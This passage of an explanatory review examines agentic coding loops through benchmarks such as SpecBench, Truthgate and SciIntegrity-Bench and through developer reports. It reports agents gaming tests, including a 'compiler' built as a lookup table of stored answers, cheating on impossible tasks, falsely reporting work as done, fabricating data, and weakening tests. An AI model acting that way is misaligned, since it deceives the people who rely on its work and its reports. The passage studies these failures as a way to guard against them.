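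### More rounds against the same visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests cover each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The agents worked inside outer loops that sent them back to improve their code, including one modelled on Huntley's Ralph loop.

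Nearly all the agents ended with high scores on the visible tests. In Claude Code, these scores barely differed between the three types of outer loop, but with each type the scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 points lower.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, real attempt by Codex | 53% | 43% |
| "C compiler" from the same run, with stored answers | 97% | 0% |
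| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler written by Claude under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The second program looks up outputs in a 2,900-line table instead of compiling anything. Codex built the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The outer loop kept whichever version passed the most visible tests, so it selected this program over the real compiler it already had.

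Such deliberate tricks were rare. The database is more typical. Each feature worked, but the agent hadn't built the shared parts that let them work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose), but much of it is ordinary failure at a harder test. The last compiler mainly failed to reject invalid programs, and its developers had tested it on a large standard suite that contained only valid ones.

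The gap between visible and hidden scores persisted with more rounds, and under two of the three loops, including the Ralph-style one, it grew late in the run. The code didn't necessarily get worse, because the gap also grows when both scores rise and the visible one rises faster. An earlier study by the same group, on code for graphics processors, is easier to interpret. It compared the share of tasks in which the agent sped up a piece of code in isolation with the share in which training a whole model also became faster. The difference grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, so the later steps mostly improved the measured score and not the result users care about. A re-check loop that stops the first time the work passes has less opportunity to widen this gap than one that keeps trying to raise the score.

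Adding more visible tests, the obvious remedy, had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for one database task but widened by 25 points for the C compiler.

The earlier study also tried a form of re-checking, in which the agent reviewed its own history at certain points for signs that it was exploiting the measure. The harness included any warning in later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving the real one.

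| When the agent reviewed its work | Graphics code | Algorithm puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each rise in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, for no obvious reason, so a developer shouldn't count on that benefit. Reviewing each improvement helped with graphics code but hurt performance on the puzzles. Asking the agent to look again without new evidence was unreliable, as it was in the experiments on who judges completion.

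### Letting the agent report that it is stuck

Some agents cheat less if the loop offers another way to end. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by requesting human help when they found an error in the task. On one set of impossible tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on the ordinary tasks fell slightly.

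The prompt can also affect whether an agent admits a failure. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model worked on tasks whose tests couldn't all pass. When the prompt asked it to say if it couldn't get every test to pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it submitted the work as "done" in 4 of 12 runs, though it still mentioned the failing test each time. The harness detected this by re-running the original tests and logging every file change.

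*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested the opposite instruction. Agents had to write a scientific report from data that turned out to be missing, and one prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Many agents made up data with or without this prompt, but they were less likely to admit it with the prompt. This is relevant to any loop that accepts only one ending, such as the Ralph plugin, where a blocked agent can only print the promised phrase falsely or continue until the cap.

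### How code changes when each round adds requirements

Work can also pass every check and still become harder to maintain. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other languages, so an early shortcut makes later stages harder. The stages resemble a Ralph loop that works through a list of features, but they don't ask the agent to re-check finished work.

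The researchers tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches:

```
weight of a function = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths / total weight
```

Erosion increased during 77% of the runs, and verbosity increased during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the cost of a stage more than doubled. No agent solved a whole problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages.

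Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects that have public histories. The agents' code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose, and erosion had increased in only 53% of the public projects. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as per commit in the public projects. That overstates the difference, because a stage adds a whole set of features and a commit can change only a few lines.

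Asking for cleaner code improved code quality from the start but mostly didn't stop it from declining. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Some of the drop in the pass rate may be due to selection, because the 14.8% comes from the model's best run with the ordinary prompt.

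The study didn't test agents going back over the same requirements, so it can't show whether re-checking alone makes code worse. This is worth testing because, in the comparison of 17 designs, nearly every agent that was told its work had failed then changed files, and the researchers graded only whether the result worked. Measuring erosion and verbosity in the files before and after such a message would show whether the code got worse.

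## Reports from people who use these loops

Developers have also described running loops on their own projects, which are often far larger than the tasks in experiments. These reports are weaker evidence than experiments because nobody ran the same project without the loop, developers choose projects that seem likely to suit a loop, and they rarely write about runs that produce nothing useful.

### Three months on a programming language

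Huntley's own main example is Cursed, a programming language that resembles Go but uses Gen Z slang for its keywords: "slay" declares a function and "damn" returns a value. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* (September 2025), Huntley says he had never written a compiler before. Cursed can interpret programs directly or compile them for macOS, Linux and Windows. In *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Willison mentions more than 17 programming exercises from the site LeetCode that run in the language.

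Cursed was also unfinished. Huntley's planning prompt from July set an "ultimate goal" of a full standard library and a compiler written in Cursed itself. In September, many of the library packages were incomplete and the compiler still had to be rewritten in Cursed. The sample program in his announcement uses "struct" and "null", although the list of keywords above it gives "squad" and "nah". Either the compiler accepts both or the sample breaks the language's rules. Huntley reports no cost or test results, so readers can't judge how close the loop came to its goal.

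The July account describes much more human help than the "simple prompt" credited in the September post. When compilation errors filled Claude's context window, for example, Huntley gave the error file to Google's Gemini and had it write a plan. He also relied on tests to reject bad code. Each new session starts without the earlier sessions' reasoning, so he had the agent note beside each test why it was written. He found that these notes helped later sessions decide whether to fix a failing test or delete it. He recommends the method only for new projects, expects it to get them about 90% done, and says it needs a senior engineer to guide it.

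### A C compiler with outside tests

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a similar project in much more detail. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. Like Huntley's agent, each copy ran in an endless shell loop that started a fresh session each time. In each session, the agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and released the task. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

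Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected established compiler test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Agents would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample so that it could detect its own regressions, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

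This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures that agents can divide among themselves, but the kernel is a single program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established free compiler, as a reference. His script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the script could move some of Claude's files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the cause. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files.

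Besides flagging unfinished work, this check gave the agent the rough location of the error, which should help agents fix more errors as well as catch more.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler suites, including one of GCC's own. But it relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 machines, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still unreliable. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from committing such changes. When he later tried to fix the remaining limitations, new work still often broke existing features.

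Outsiders found further weaknesses. In the comparison *CCC vs GCC*, the compiler processed all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but linking failed. Carlini had used GCC's linker for his demonstration, which may explain the different result. According to daily.dev's summary, SQLite, a widely used database program, ran 737 to 158,000 times slower than when GCC compiled it, and the settings meant to produce faster programs had no effect. Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiled code more efficient, but warned that it was still inefficient. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical review with real tests, shows the compiler accepting a program with incompatible types that GCC rejects.

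Slow output and a failure to reject invalid programs are both easy to miss with tests that check only whether valid programs run correctly.

### What the loop contributed

Carlini's project is good evidence that a loop can get a large, testable project most of the way to a working product. It is much weaker evidence that re-checking helps, because the loop, like Huntley's script, had no completion gate, and most sessions moved on to the next failing test or missing feature. Carlini used a loop because Claude Code would otherwise do part of the job and then wait for instructions. Something had to keep it going, but a person typing "continue" 2,000 times might have got the same result.

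The model clearly mattered, because Carlini had set the same project for earlier models in the Claude 4 series and they did worse. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile the kernel. He doesn't say how much he changed the harness between models, so some of the improvement could have come from better tests. Opus 4.6 is now several versions old, and a current model might well remove some of the defects.

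The choice of project mattered too. Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code for Modular, and Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes him as generally impressed. Lattner points out that compilers are unusually easy for a model to learn because they have a well-established structure and a clear test of success. Carlini also had a finished compiler to compare against. Huntley was inventing a new language, so he had no reference compiler. That may be one reason his project was less complete after three months, although he also used older models and a different set-up.

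### Enthusiasts and sceptics

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, gave loops their best-known endorsement in June 2026. "I don't prompt Claude anymore," he said in an interview, because he now wrote loops that did it for him. According to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), these loops also work out what to build next, so they do much more than re-check finished work. The same summary reports that each Anthropic engineer merges 200% more changes per day than before the company adopted Claude Code. That figure measures activity rather than task success, and it covers the whole product, not just loops. Cherny also has an interest in the product's success.

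Three weeks later, Armin Ronacher opened *The Coming Loop* with a quote from Cherny and reported little success with loops on code he cares about. He mainly complains that models respond to a failure by adding a local safeguard instead of changing the design so that the failure can't happen. Each pass of a loop may add another safeguard, which makes the program harder to understand while it appears more robust. Tests wouldn't normally reveal this, because unnecessary safeguards rarely make a test fail. Orlanski and colleagues measured a similar decline when agents kept extending their own code, though not when they re-checked it.

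Ronacher thinks hands-off use of Claude Code produced worse code in mid-2026 than his more closely supervised work did in autumn 2025. He presents this as a matter of taste, and he has no measurements that separate the effect of the loop from that of the newer models.

He does use loops for other work. He has used them to port MiniJinja, a program for filling in text templates, to the Go language, and he recommends them for performance experiments and security scans. In these jobs the agent either translates existing code or produces something that nobody needs to maintain. GitHub Next describes another port, a TypeScript version of the Python data library pandas, which a loop is building almost entirely by itself. The loop rejects any change that makes an existing test fail. In a port, as in Carlini's kernel work, the agent's results can be checked against those of an existing program that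 the agent didn't write.

Wojcik's *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) is one of the few reports of failure. He had published his own Ralph script, and one night he set it to run for 50 iterations. In the morning he didn't like the result and couldn't tell what needed fixing. He blames small deviations that accumulated from one commit to the next. Other runs got stuck because an agent repeatedly adjusted a browser test to match a page element that didn't exist, or waited all night for permission to run a command. When his credit ran out, the loop froze without an error message.

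Wojcik now mostly supervises two sessions himself. Claude Sonnet does the work in one, and the stronger Claude Opus reviews and corrects it in the other with a fresh context. He still trusts the unattended loop with software updates and tightly specified tasks. On other tasks, he finds that the tests pass because they cover what Claude built rather than what he needed, which is how the expired timer would get past them.

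In *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, Kenny (2026) found that looping until the tests passed worked only when the tests described the whole job. Otherwise, a screen could look complete but store nothing. His harness now sends a real user's request through the product and checks what changed. It also freezes the requests and scoring rules so that the agent can't alter them. If the test environment is broken, the harness records no score, because the agent might otherwise try to repair code that already works.

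*Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) describes a much more modest loop in everyday use, a shell script for tests that fail and then pass when rerun. The script sends details of each failure to Claude, and Codex reviews the resulting change for up to five rounds. Claude can edit the tests as well as the application, so it could hide a fault by weakening a test, and Codex has to catch that.

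Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* (2026), published in August and republished by O'Reilly in November, takes a position between the enthusiasts and the sceptics. He says he can now largely rely on the loop features in Claude Code and Codex, but he watches the agents closely when they work on security or finance, and avoids loops when he can't define what "good" means. He once asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes that would fill gaps in his own. He read the research and nearly published the changes without examining the code before he realised they would make his product more complicated for little benefit. A completion gate wouldn't have caught this, because the agent had done what he asked.

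Osmani therefore wants a separate agent to check the work, and warns that the small model behind Claude Code's goal mode doesn't fill that role. The experiments that varied the judge give his advice only limited support. Practitioners rarely have their own measurements. One LessWrong commenter who uses a fresh context to judge each pass admitted, "I don't have any benchmarks, just vibes", but thought it helped a bit.

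### What people spent

At a Y Combinator hackathon, a team left coding agents running in loops overnight and produced six code repositories. The team spent a little under $800 on about 1,100 commits, and each agent, running on Claude Sonnet, cost about $10.50 an hour. A commit can contain anything from a finished feature to a mistake, so these figures don't measure the cost of working software. Wojcik is scathing about claims that Ralph can build production software by itself for $10 an hour.

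In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike reports that his team's agents reached that level of spending and delivered many improvements. But the same money could have paid a good engineer, and within a couple of days the team had cut the bill sharply while keeping most of its speed. The bill covered all the team's coding agents, so it doesn't measure the cost of re-checking.

Carlini says his $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. That is probably true, but judging the loop requires comparing it with another way of using the same model and budget, and none of these reports includes that comparison.

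Osmani had already urged caution about token costs in June, in his essay *Loop Engineering*. He later advised watching for wasteful repetition. If an agent runs the same command a third time and the result hasn't changed since the second, it is probably time to stop. One of his sample goals is to make a web page faster, with a limit of ten turns and an early stop if two turns in a row bring no improvement.

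### The dispute over an honest exit

The Ralph plugin's instructions forbid the agent to print its promised phrase falsely. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to how they do this. The instructions tell the agent that even if it believes the task is impossible or that it has been running too long, "you MUST NOT output a false promise statement". They also include the line "Trust the process." *Claude Code ralph-loop markdown from anthropics/claude-code via opensrc* (remorses, 2026) reproduces a command file from March with a similar rule, which applies "even if you think you're stuck".

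The rule against false completion claims makes sense, because a loop is useless if the agent can leave it by lying. But if the task is impossible, the agent must either lie or keep working, and an unattended run without a limit could continue indefinitely at the user's expense.

The post's author was more concerned about Claude than about the bill. Claude Opus 4.5, when asked to evaluate the plugins, called the wording a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty", and it raised the same concern every time the author asked. It was willing to redesign the plugin to do the same job while giving the agent more trust and freedom. The author argued that changing the text would be an easy way for Anthropic to honour its public commitments to Claude, and filed a request.

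These replies don't settle whether the model experiences anything. In the sample question, the author asked Claude about "possible model welfare concerns" and whether it would feel uncomfortable working under any of the plugins, which invites a complaint. Getting the same reply repeatedly shows that Claude answers such questions consistently. To learn how much the wording shaped the answer, the author could have asked a neutral question, or asked the same question about plugins that nobody objects to. The case for changing the plugin doesn't depend on whether the model experiences anything, because users are also worse off when an agent can't report that it is stuck.

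Goal mode in Claude Code removes part of the problem by having a second model decide when the work is done. In June 2026 the author had Claude Fable 5 try it and note any concerns, this time with less effort and with the original complaint as a reference. The model's report was favourable. It noted that it never had to declare the work finished, because the loop ended once the second model found the evidence sufficient. Its main criticism was that when it asked to stop, the harness sent it back with a message that didn't acknowledge the request. For unattended runs, it proposed adding "or document why it isn't achievable" to the goal.

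With that line, the agent can meet the goal truthfully even when the task is impossible. Anthropic's documentation describes an "impossible" verdict that ends the loop, but the judge has little reason to return it when the agent only asks to stop. A written explanation gives the judge something to assess. Wojcik's script similarly lets the agent mark an unclear task as BLOCKED and go on to the next one. *responsible loop engineering* recommends that a loop also stop when the next step needs human judgment.

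In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, some agents cheated far less when they could ask for human help, which is a practical reason to offer such an exit. But agents may use an exit too soon, as the early stops in PaperBench suggest. Requiring agents to document their reason for stopping should reduce that risk, provided someone checks whether the obstacle is real.
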